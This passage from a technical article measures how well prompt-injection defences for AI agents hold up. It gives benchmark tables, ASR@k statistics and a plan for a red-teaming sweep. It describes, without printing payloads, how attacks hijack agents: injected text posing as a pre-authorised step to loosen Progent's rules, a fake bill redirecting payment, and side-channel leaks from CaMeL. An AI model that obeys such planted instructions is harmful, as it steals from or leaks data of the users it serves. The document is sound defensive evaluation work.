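| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 58.6% | 66.7% |
| Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 51.7% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 54.2% | 63.2% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
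| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 8.2% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 6.4% | 59.6% |

The first two defences change the prompt, the next four filter what the agent reads, and the last four restrict what it can do. PIGuard ties with CaMeL for first place under the fixed attack, but under AutoDojo it falls behind Protect AI and all four defences that restrict actions.

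AutoDojo scores below the fixed attack in five rows because Ma and colleagues required it to return a new text, even when an old one worked better. This let them measure what the rewriting added. They point out that a real attacker could choose the better text for each goal, and so would do at least as well as the "lower bound" column.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and attacks succeed much less often on newer ones. On GPT-5.4-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 8.7% of cases without a defence and 5.1% with PIGuard. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attack succeeded in only 0.3% of cases without a defence, so a low rate with a defence is little evidence that the defence works.

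An adaptive attack can also be weaker than a fixed one. Ma and colleagues gave four earlier adaptive attacks the same number of runs against the target as AutoDojo. Against DataFilter, the best of the four reached 5.7%, compared with 12.6% for the fixed attack and 33.4% for AutoDojo. This budget was smaller than the four attacks normally use, and two of them did better against nearly every defence when Ma and colleagues trained them on the attacks' published schedules. Readers can therefore tell little about a test's strength from the label "adaptive" unless the tester also compares the attack with simpler ones.

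The attack success rate also depended on how much the user left open. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything, and in 31.1% when the agent had to look up details such as an account number. When the user left the choice of action to a document, such as a to-do list, the rate was 54.2%, though this figure comes from only 24 cases. In one successful attack, the text looked like an ordinary bill with the attacker's account as the payee, and it contained no obvious instruction for the filter to remove. A test in which users always specify everything could miss much of this risk.

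### An adaptive attack on Progent

Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules. The check is ordinary code, but a language model writes the rules from the user's request and may loosen them as the agent works. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) aimed their attack at this model. Their planted text presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, so that the model would add it to the rules.

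The experiment used an agent built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B and the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo domains. The results are averages over three runs of the whole experiment.

| Domain | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
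| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the fixed one, succeeding 2.6% of the time compared with 4.2%. An attacker who knows about Progent can still use the fixed text, so that attacker's average success rate is at least 4.2%. Using the better text in each domain would raise it to 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that disguising the instruction made it less forceful, so the agent followed it less often. They acknowledge that the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

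Eight user tasks and Slack's five attacker goals make only 40 cases, so the fall from 10.8% to 4.2% is a difference of two or three successes per run. The workspace results can't show whether Progent reduces attack success, because the attack failed there even without it. Progent also lowered mean utility under the fixed attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

AutoDojo's results add some support for Progent. On AgentDojo, neither AutoDojo nor the fixed attack succeeded more than 8.2% of the time against Progent on any of the five models. On AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the fixed attack succeeded 51.1% of the time and AutoDojo 59.1% against GPT-4o-mini without a defence. With Progent, those rates fell to 15.2% and 12.7%, but benign utility also fell, from 46.7% to 6.7%. Neither study tried an attack designed to use only the tools that Progent's rules allow. If the manager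 asks the office assistant to pay a bill, the rules have to permit a payment, and an attacker might only need to change the account number.

### Thousands of attacks, few strategies

Running more attacks raises the lower bound only if they include one that is better than those already tried. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that automated attackers can produce thousands of successes by rewording a few strategies. The paper compared two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice scenarios. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith produced 7,132 working attacks and succeeded at least once in 68.75% of the scenarios. RL-Hammer produced 4,282 and succeeded in 33.39%.

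They then trained copies of the model to resist each tool's attacks and tested them with three attacks not used in the training. They did the same with Llama-3.1-8B, using two training methods for each model. The table shows how many of 40 test scenarios the most successful of the three attacks broke.

| Model and training method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
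| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 19 | 11 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 5 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 8 | 6 |

PISmith's attacks gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only the first difference is larger than two scenarios. The Llama comparisons are also weak evidence about the effect of having more attacks, because the two tools found similar numbers of attacks (1,783 and 1,671). On Qwen3-4B, where the numbers differed greatly, the two training methods gave opposite results. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose the 40 scenarios because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen model. The counts therefore describe known weak spots. They show that a larger collection of attacks can give worse training, but they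 don't measure how often that happens.

He and colleagues also looked for repetition directly. They used a language model to describe how each attack redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into a list of strategies. A language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well that list explained attacks from a different source. For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early. PIPETTE, their own system, rewards an attacker for finding a new strategy, and its score reached about 0.60. They haven't compared the language model's scoring with human judgements.

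Both older tools have measures to encourage variety, but these act on wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its measures by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. A report that an agent survived 7,000 attacks could have the same weakness, because 7,000 versions of one trick may reveal little more than a handful would.

PIPETTE's defence results are also lower bounds on attack success. Searches with about 250 attempts per scenario broke at most 10% of the 40 scenarios on the three models tested this way. The model writing those attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have broken more.

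### Comparing lower bounds

If every measured attack success rate is only a lower bound, the rates may rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose the measured rate is 5% for agent A and 20% for agent B. The best possible attack could succeed 90% of the time against A and 30% against B.

This is a good objection to the claim that A is safer than B against every permitted attack, but the rates are still direct estimates of how the two agents fare against the attack the tester used. Nasr and colleagues' search broke 75% of scenarios on GPT-5 Mini without a defence and 47% with spotlighting. A buyer who expects attackers with similar methods and budgets can use that comparison if the report describes the search in enough detail. The buyer can't assume that spotlighting would help as much against a different attack.

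A high lower bound can also be enough to reject a set-up. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with spotlighting, the search succeeded in 99% of scenarios. A buyer who can't tolerate that success rate from an attacker with 800 queries can reject the set-up without knowing the exact value of V. A low measured rate isn't enough to accept a set-up, because it is only a lower bound. Showing that A is safer than B against every permitted attack requires an upper bound for A that is below a lower bound for B, and running more attacks can't provide that upper bound.

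### Formal guarantees for some agent designs

A mathematical proof can supply an upper bound if the agent's design limits what an injection can do. Dongol proves one for agents that fix their plan before reading any untrusted content. A monitor, trusted software outside the model, checks each tool call. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. Dongol shows that injections then can't leak more than the same agent would reveal if its model ignored them. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, has verified this "fence theorem".

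Withdrawing an agent's tool for sending messages prevents injected instructions from leaking data through it only if the agent loses the tool before any untrusted content arrives. If the agent reads an email and then a secret before losing the tool, an injection in the email can make it send the secret. If it loses the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, it can already have leaked private data that was in its memory.

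The theorem covers every wording of the planted text, which no set of test attacks could do, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.
- Each injection triggers a single tool call.
- The moments at which the model obeys an injection don't depend on the user's secrets or on the monitor's responses.

The proof doesn't cover poisoned tools, or agents whose model chooses every call as it goes along. It also covers only leaks, not an injection that makes the office assistant pay a stranger without revealing anything. Withdrawing the payment tool would stop that payment too, but the assistant then couldn't pay a genuine bill after reading it. Dongol notes that a monitor could satisfy the definition of security by refusing every call, so a developer has to measure utility separately.

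CaMeL also relies on its design instead of trying to recognise malicious text. One model writes a program from the user's request alone, and another reads untrusted data but can't call tools. The system then checks where each argument of a tool call came from. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and similar defences because the attack was certain to fail against these designs in most of the chosen scenarios. They recommend testing them on tasks where the agent's next action depends on what it reads.

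Designs like CaMeL have gaps that a tester can look for. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user may paste in an attacker's text, which the system then treats as trusted. CaMeL's developers also found two ways to leak data from it through indirect signals, such as whether an error occurs, and they don't claim to prevent misleading text in the agent's answers. In Ma and colleagues' tests on five models, neither attack succeeded against CaMeL in more than 1.8% of cases. However, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed only 26.3% of its legitimate tasks with CaMeL, compared with 66.7% without a defence.

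## How attack success grows with the number of attempts

Few agents come with such a proof, so testers usually have to measure how often the persistent stranger succeeds with 100 emails. Suppose a single email gets the payment in 1% of cases. A hundred emails might then succeed 63% of the time, or still only 1%. The rate depends on how the 1% is distributed over the scenarios and on whether the attacker learns from failures.

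### From one attempt to many

Suppose that each attempt in scenario *i* succeeds with chance p_i, whatever happened in earlier attempts. All *k* attempts then fail with chance (1 − p_i)^k, so at least one succeeds with chance 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. ASR@k is the average of this over the *m* scenarios:

ASR@k = (1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k].

With *k* = 1, this is the ordinary ASR, the average of the p_i. For larger *k*, the average alone isn't enough to calculate it. The three invented agents below have the same single-attempt ASR.

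| Chance of success per attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every scenario | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% in half the scenarios, 0% in the rest | 5% | 33% | 50% |
| 100% in one scenario out of 20, 0% in the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

For a given ASR@1, ASR@k is highest when each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, in every scenario. This is because the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)^k, rises steeply while *p* is small and then levels off, so making an easy scenario easier adds little to ASR@k when k is large. If a measured ASR@k is below the equal-chance figure, some scenarios are harder to attack than others, the attempts are not independent, or both.

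### Estimating ASR@k from recorded attempts

A tester doesn't know p_i, only that *c* of *n* recorded attempts succeeded in that scenario. Putting c/n in place of p_i seems natural, but it gives too low an answer on average, because the formula levels off and chance errors in c/n therefore pull it down more than up. An unbiased estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With 2 successes in 20 attempts and k = 10, it is (10 × 9)/(20 × 19), or 24%, so the estimate is 76%. Using c/n = 10% would have given 65%. The tester calculates this for each scenario and averages the results. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) popularised the estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, where *k* was the number of programs a model could submit for one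 problem.

The estimator needs at least *k* recorded attempts per scenario. If the number of recorded attempts, *n*, is exactly *k*, it returns 1 for a scenario when any attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise, so recording more than *k* attempts makes the result less noisy.

It also assumes that the order of the attempts doesn't matter. That is reasonable when the tester sends the same email 20 times or draws stored attacks at random. But when an attacker revises its text after each failure, attempt 20 isn't interchangeable with attempt 1, so the tester has to run the search from the beginning several times and count how many searches succeed within *k* attempts.

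### Claude Opus 4.5 and its resistant scenarios

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which used AgentDojo to attack an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Average attack success rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, two attempts would have been enough to pass 80%. Success grew more slowly because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

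A public competition later that year had far more attempts. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that people made more than 2 million attempts on 50 agents and broke all of them, with about 60,000 violations in total, or roughly 3% of attempts. But with an average of 40,000 attempts per agent, even a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt would break an agent with 98% probability.

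Gray Swan built its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from attacks collected in this way, keeping those that worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. Anthropic's system card for the model charts two versions of the test, one limited to indirect injections and one that adds direct injections and jailbreaks. The Decoder doesn't specify which version its figures describe. If they come from the combined version, some of the differences between scenarios may be due to the kind of attack.

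If every attempt had a 4.7% chance of success in every scenario, ten attempts would have succeeded at least once in 38% of scenarios, and a hundred attempts in 99%. The observed rate is close to this estimate at ten attempts but far below it at a hundred, so at least some scenarios must be much more resistant than the average suggests.

The figures also imply that, if attempts are independent, at least 27% of scenarios have less than a 2% chance of a successful attack per attempt. A scenario with a chance of 2% or more would survive a hundred attempts at most 13% of the time, so such scenarios alone can't account for the 37% that survive.

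A simple model fits all three figures closely. In this model, each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%, which gives 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other models also fit, including ones where attacks have a small chance of success in the more resistant scenarios. Even so, Opus 4.5's robustness clearly varied between scenarios in the benchmark.

### Claude Opus 5 and later models

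Anthropic has since retired ART because its models scored too well on it. The system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a successor, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 stored attacks chosen because they worked on several models. The last column below shows the success rate 15 attempts would reach if an attempt had the same chance of success in every scenario.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, equal chances |
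|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

Scenarios differ in vulnerability for all three models. For Opus 5, the gap remains even if rounding hides a true single-attempt rate of 0.15%, which would give 2.2% after 15 attempts. The gap is small in absolute terms, though, and the curve provides little evidence of where success would level off, because 15 attempts with such a low chance of success can't exhaust the vulnerable scenarios.

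One scenario could account for the whole result. If each attempt had a 5.6% chance of success in one scenario and none in the other 27, the average success rate would be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% for fifteen. A developer might be able to fix that specific weakness, but would have no such clear target if the same risk were spread over all 28 scenarios. The two averages don't show which is true, so a report should include the results for each scenario.

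The card's tests with other attackers show this variation more directly because they measure both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success. These are the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking and without additional safeguards.

| Environment | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken, equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
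| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Graphical interface | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 41 of 129 |

Coding and the graphical interface have almost the same success rate per attempt, but the successes in coding came from 13 scenarios, while the graphical interface's roughly 15 all came from one. In the browser test, attacks succeeded in only 11 of the 129 scenarios, where about four in ten attempts worked. Retrying helped less there than an attacker might expect, because attacks on a scenario usually succeeded early or not at all.

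In the browser test without safeguards, Claude Sonnet 5 was more robust than Opus 5, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. Attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 3.70% against Opus 5, a fourfold difference, while the number of scenarios broken was similar, at 9 and 11. The per-attempt rate is closer to the risk from an attacker with one attempt, and the scenario count is closer to the risk from an attacker with ten.

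Other models had higher attack success rates than Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark. After 15 attempts, the rate was 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 according to The Decoder, and 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, Anthropic calls it the company's most robust so far on this benchmark. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with a safeguard that can pass a blocked request to the older Opus 4.8, but tested Opus 5 without additional safeguards. Any improvement over Opus 5 could therefore come from the model, the safeguard or both.

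Measured attack success against Gemini 4 is much higher for new attacks than for stored ones. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks transferred from Gray Swan's arena succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. Their own swarm, which wrote new attacks for each scenario, succeeded in 13% of scenarios on Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. The swarm's goals were also harmless, so adaptation alone doesn't explain the difference. Still, if success with stored attacks barely rises with more attempts, that may only mean the attacks are out of date.

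Few companies publish enough data to show how attack success grows with the number of attempts. In a 2026 comparison of safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic did. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score.

### Why intervals should resample scenarios

The graphical-interface test of Opus 5 included 2,800 attack attempts, of which about 15 succeeded. Treating the attempts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 0.9% for the success rate. That interval applies only to repeats of the test by Anthropic on the same 14 scenarios. A buyer wants to know the success rate in other scenarios of the same kind, and for estimating that rate the sample size is 14 scenarios.

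The tester estimates the uncertainty in the success rate by resampling whole scenarios. They draw 14 scenarios at random from the original 14, allowing repeats, and keep all 200 attempts for each one drawn. They then recalculate the success rate, repeat the process several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated rates.

In this case, everything depends on how often the one broken scenario is drawn. It is missing from 35% of the draws and appears up to three times in almost all the others. The interval for the success rate therefore runs from 0% to 1.6%, almost three times as wide as the one based on attempts. For ASR@200, measured at 1 in 14 or 7%, it runs from 0% to 21%. Making 2,000 attempts per scenario instead of 200 would hardly narrow either interval, but adding scenarios would. (Resampling breaks down when no attack succeeds at all, since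 every draw then gives zero.)

Scenarios can also be related to one another. AgentDojo's 144 banking scenarios combine 16 user tasks with 9 attacker goals, so one goal that the model always refuses affects 16 scenarios. If the claim is meant to cover new attacker goals, the tester should resample the goals, keeping each goal's scenarios together.

Small changes in the number of broken scenarios are often due to chance. When Anthropic added probes that inspect tool outputs, the share of successful coding attempts against Claude Mythos 5 fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The probes probably didn't make the model easier to attack. A scenario counts as broken if any of its 200 attempts succeeds, so a few lucky attempts in different scenarios can change the count.

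### Testing whether the attacker learns

Independent retries can only produce a flattening curve. Each attempt adds less than the one before, because the easy scenarios tend to be broken first, leaving the hard ones. For the same reason, the success rate per attempt on the unbroken scenarios can't rise, and it stays constant only if they are all equally hard.

A rising rate is therefore a sign that later attempts are better than earlier ones. If S(k) is the share of scenarios still unbroken after *k* attempts, independence requires

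S(320) ≥ S(150)^(320/150).

In the DeepMind swarm study, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 queries from another copy of Argon in 87% of scenarios. If the queries were independent retries, it should have withstood 320 queries in at least 74% of scenarios, but it did so in 66%.

The table shows attack success rates per query against five defenders, calculated among unbroken scenarios. It omits GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which each had one unbroken scenario at both points.

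| Defender | Unbroken after 150 | Unbroken after 320 | Success per query, first 150 | Success per query, next 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87 of 100 | 66 of 100 | 0.09% | 0.16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.72% | 0.72% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 0.78% | 0.96% |
| Kimi K3 | 5 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 2.3% | 0.6% |

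The estimated rate against Argon rose by a factor of about 1.75 (95% interval about 0.9 to 3.5), based on 13 broken scenarios in the first period and 21 in the next. At a constant rate, attackers would have broken about 13 scenarios in the second period, around eight fewer than they did. This difference alone suggests that the rate rose but does not establish it.

A constant rate also assumes that the 100 scenarios, which have different tools and goals, are equally hard for the attacker. The results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 make that unlikely. If the scenarios differ in difficulty, independent retries should have produced a falling rate, so even the flat rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash would be a sign that the attacker improved. The rate did fall for Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, but too few scenarios remained to show much about the attacker.

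The swarm could learn because its agents saw a score after every query and could read one another's best texts. A rising success rate could in principle have another cause, such as a fixed schedule that happened to put the best texts last.

Jain and colleagues recorded the first round of their 15-round contests separately, which allows a sharper test of whether retries are independent. Attackers had succeeded in 35 of the 945 contests by the end of the third round, but only 3 of those successes came in the first round. If retries were independent, a success within three rounds would be at least as likely to come in the first round as in the second or third, so we would expect about 12 or more of the 35 in the first round. The chance of seeing 3 or fewer would be below one in a thousand. This result and the comparison in which attackers without access to their earlier attempts never won both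 suggest that attackers learn from earlier attempts.

The success rate per round in these contests generally declined after the third round. An attacker can thus learn quickly at first and still have a success curve that flattens later, once only the hardest scenarios remain. A flattening curve isn't evidence that the attacker has stopped learning or that the unbroken scenarios are safe.

### Predicting success beyond the tested budget

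A firm that has tested an agent with 100 attempts may want to predict how often attackers would succeed with 10,000. ASR@k has no unbiased estimate when *k* is larger than the number of recorded attempts, so the firm has to make an assumption about the scenarios where no attempt has succeeded yet.

If attempts are independent, ASR@k can't fall as attempts are added, and it can't rise faster than it would if every scenario were equally hard. Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts therefore implies between 2.0% and 18% after 150, before allowing for sampling error. This range widens quickly as the number of attempts grows.

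A narrower prediction needs a model of how common very resistant scenarios are. When researchers gave language models many attempts at mathematics problems, and attackers many attempts at jailbreaks, the results often fitted a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the success rate fell by the same factor with each tenfold increase in attempts. This is puzzling at first, because within a single scenario the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster.

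Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the power law in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* After *k* independent attempts, the scenarios that remain unbroken are mostly those whose chance of success per attempt is below about 1/k. If the share of scenarios with a chance below *x* is proportional to x^a for small *x*, the unbroken share falls roughly in proportion to k^(−a). For example, if a = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the unbroken share. When the success rate is close to 100%, its negative logarithm nearly equals the unbroken share, so it follows the same power law, as observed.

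Schaeffer and colleagues estimated how the chances of success were distributed across problems and calculated the power law from that distribution, instead of fitting a line to the average results. This cut the relative error in the predicted exponent by about a factor of ten, which is another reason to record the number of successes in every scenario when testing agents.

One test is to predict the Opus 4.5 result for a hundred attempts from the results for one and ten. A power law fitted to those two points predicts 68%, fairly close to the actual 63%. A beta distribution, a flexible curve that statisticians often use for unknown probabilities, also fits both points exactly but predicts 85%. Ten attempts provide too little information about the resistant scenarios to choose between the two curves.

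Even the hundred-attempt result leaves the longer run open. The next table compares three assumptions about Opus 4.5.

| Assumed chance per attempt | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7% in every scenario | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| 7.5% in 63% of scenarios, none in the rest | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |
| 7.5% in 63% of scenarios, 0.01% in the rest | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 86% |

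The reported figures are inconsistent with equal chances, but they fit both of the last two rows. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a test of 100 attempts would almost never reveal the weakness, yet an attacker with 10,000 attempts would succeed at least once in most of the scenarios that had looked safe. A power law through the results for 10 and 100 attempts gives an even higher success rate, 92%.

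*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies a related problem in which the prompts vary as well as the model's responses. A developer may test a model on a few thousand prompts, but the model may receive millions after release. For each tested prompt, Jones and colleagues estimated its chance of producing a given harmful behaviour, even when that chance was far too small to detect by ordinary sampling. They found that the highest chances in a sample grew predictably with the number of prompts, and used this to forecast risks at up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

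The same idea could help forecast attack success when many strangers each send the office assistant a different email. The forecast assumes that the later emails come from the same population as the tested ones. It would fail if the strangers began sharing successful texts, because the new emails would be systematically better than the old ones.

Learning causes the same problem for any forecast that assumes retries are independent. A tester who had stopped the Argon search at 150 queries would have underestimated the attacker's success at 320. Forecasts can also be too high, for example when a firm blocks a sender after ten suspicious emails but the test used to fit the model had no such limit.

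Extrapolation is most useful when the attempts are repeats or random draws, the system will stay the same, and the prediction is only slightly beyond the recorded budget. If a firm's decision depends on what an attacker who learns from earlier attempts can do with 1,000 attempts, the tester should run searches of that length on at least a sample of the scenarios.

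## How to design the sweep

A search of 1,000 attempts is expensive even against one agent, and a sweep repeats it for every combination of agent, attacker and scenario. The tester therefore has to decide which searches are worth running before starting the sweep. Suppose the office manager's firm is choosing among five assistants and wants to know how well each one resists the stranger and stronger attackers.

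### The procedure

1. Fix the systems and the attacker's goals. The tester records each assistant's full set-up, then writes 50 scenarios with goals that code can check.
2. Choose the levels on each axis.
3. Drop the combinations that no real attacker could have.
4. Choose the attack for each remaining cell.
5. Set the stopping rule, and decide how to count runs that crash.
6. Run the cells in mixed order, resetting the environment before every attempt.
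7. Report every cell, including those where no attack succeeded.

For the second step, the firm chooses a budget of 200 attempts and three levels on each of the other axes. Each level in the table includes everything in the level above it, so the best attack can't do worse at a lower level in the table.

| Level | Scope | Visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Body of an email | Knows that an assistant exists; learns whether each attempt worked |
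| 2 | Also calendar invitations | Also knows the system prompt and tool descriptions |
| 3 | Also the calendar tool's description | Also sees a transcript of each attempt |

An episode is one run of one agent on one scenario with one planted text. The full grid needs

3 scopes × 3 levels of visibility × 5 agents × 50 scenarios × 200 attempts = 450,000 episodes.

Jain and colleagues ran 945 contests, totaling 13,189 rounds, in about 104 hours. If each episode took as long as one of those rounds, 450,000 episodes run one after another would take nearly five months. They would probably take longer, because Jain's defenders had no tools to call. Running episodes in parallel would reduce the time but not the total cost.

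Writing the scenarios can also be expensive. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its test bed of over 50 simulated environments and 6,682 tasks took more than 16,000 expert hours and $120,000 in API credits. A firm with a smaller budget is usually better off adapting an existing test bed.

The third step removes one cell here. An attacker who writes the calendar tool's description knows what it says, so the widest scope can't be combined with the lowest visibility. Dropping the cell leaves 400,000 episodes. The report should mark the cell "not tested", because readers could mistake a blank or a zero for a good result.

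A scenario can also make an attack impossible. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long conversations with agents, runs an attack on a scenario only if the scenario supplies the tools and attacker capabilities the attack needs. A sweep should drop a scenario from all the compared cells if it fails this test in any one of them. Otherwise the cells would contain different tasks, which might explain a difference between their results.

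In the fourth step, the tester runs the same search program in every cell and gives it whatever that cell allows. If the program carries lessons from one scenario to the next, as the swarm of Kurakin and colleagues could, its results depend on the order of the scenarios. The tester can clear the program's memory before each scenario, or use one fixed order and report it.

If the environment isn't reset between attempts, a payment made in attempt 3 will still be in the bank records when attempt 4 begins, and the success check might count it twice.

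### Reading smaller budgets from one long run

The firm can cover budgets of 1, 10 and 200 attempts with a single run of up to 200 attempts per scenario, as long as the tester records which attempt first succeeded. A scenario first broken at attempt 37 counts as unbroken at a budget of 10 and as broken at 50. ASR@k is the share of scenarios first broken at attempt *k* or earlier. If 5 of the 50 scenarios are broken within 10 attempts and 15 within 200, ASR@10 is 10% and ASR@200 is 30%.

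This method is common in testing optimisation algorithms. *COCO* (Hansen, Tušar and colleagues, 2016) sets no budget in advance and records how many calls an algorithm needs to reach a given quality of solution. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does the same with dollars spent by agents on hacking challenges, counting a challenge as solved at a budget of *x* dollars only if the agent spent no more than *x* on it.

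The method assumes that the attacker doesn't plan around its limit. An attacker with 200 attempts may spend the first 20 finding out how the assistant reacts, while one with 10 would send its most promising text immediately. The first 10 attempts of the long search would then understate what an attacker limited to 10 can do. *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) draws this distinction for search programs built on language models, and adds separate runs with half the budget. The firm's tester could also rerun a sample of scenarios with a limit of 10, or avoid telling the attacker its limit.

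The tester also has to choose the success check before the search starts, because the check determines when a search ends and what feedback the attacker gets. In Jain and colleagues' data, 13 contests stopped early because of events that didn't count as successes under the final check. The overall success rate is between 11.4% and 12.8%, depending on how those contests would have continued.

### What each saving costs

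Stopping each search at its first success doesn't change the ASR@k curve. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, the average search would end after 49 attempts instead of 200. Stopping early saves far fewer attempts against robust agents. Jain and colleagues stopped at the first success and still ran 93% of the possible rounds, because most contests never had a success.

A tester who stops at the first success doesn't learn how many attempts would have succeeded in each scenario. That count is valuable for a fixed attack, because its attempts are interchangeable. Suppose again that each attempt has a 2% chance of success in all 50 scenarios, so the true ASR@10 is 18%. An estimate from first successes alone would typically be off by 5.5 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 points for an estimate from all 200 attempts per scenario. With an adaptive attack, attempts after the first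 success add little information, because the attacker already has a text that works. The tester can stop there and replay that text several times to see how reliable it is.

The other savings reduce the grid itself.

| Design | Episodes | What the tester loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 450,000 | – |
| 100 attempts instead of 200 | 225,000 | Any success after attempt 100 |
| 25 scenarios instead of 50 | 225,000 | Precision: a measured 20% has a 95% interval of 9–39% instead of 11–33% |
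| 5 cells instead of 9 | 250,000 | Most combinations of scope and visibility |

Using fewer scenarios does the most harm where an agent looks safest. If no attack succeeds in 50 scenarios, the 95% interval reaches 7%, but with 25 scenarios it reaches 13%. Very small cells are almost uninformative. When Jain and colleagues raised the contests in nine of their cells from 5 to 60, the average interval width fell from 57 percentage points to 18. If the firm has to halve the cost, it should usually cut attempts before scenarios. If it needs results for 200 attempts, it can run those longer searches on a random subset of scenarios.

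Using the same scenarios in every cell makes comparisons somewhat more precise without adding scenarios. Suppose the attacker breaks 10 of 50 scenarios through email and 16 of 50 when it can also use calendar invitations. With two unrelated sets of scenarios, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. If the sets are identical and the 16 include all of the first 10, the only changes are six newly broken scenarios, and chance would produce such a one-sided result about 3% of the time.

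Statistical models can make further use of shared scenarios by estimating how hard each one is. NIST, the US standards institute, tested such models on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. The statistical models quantified uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression. The benchmarks didn't test attacks, so the gain for a sweep could differ.

### One axis at a time or all combinations

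The five-cell design starts from the stranger and changes one axis at a time, adding two wider scopes and two higher levels of visibility. A full factorial design runs all nine combinations of scope and visibility. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends changing one factor at a time as a first step when there are many factors and little time, but warns that this can't detect interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

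In these invented results for one assistant, calendar invitations help only an attacker who can see transcripts, perhaps because the transcripts show how the assistant reads an invitation.

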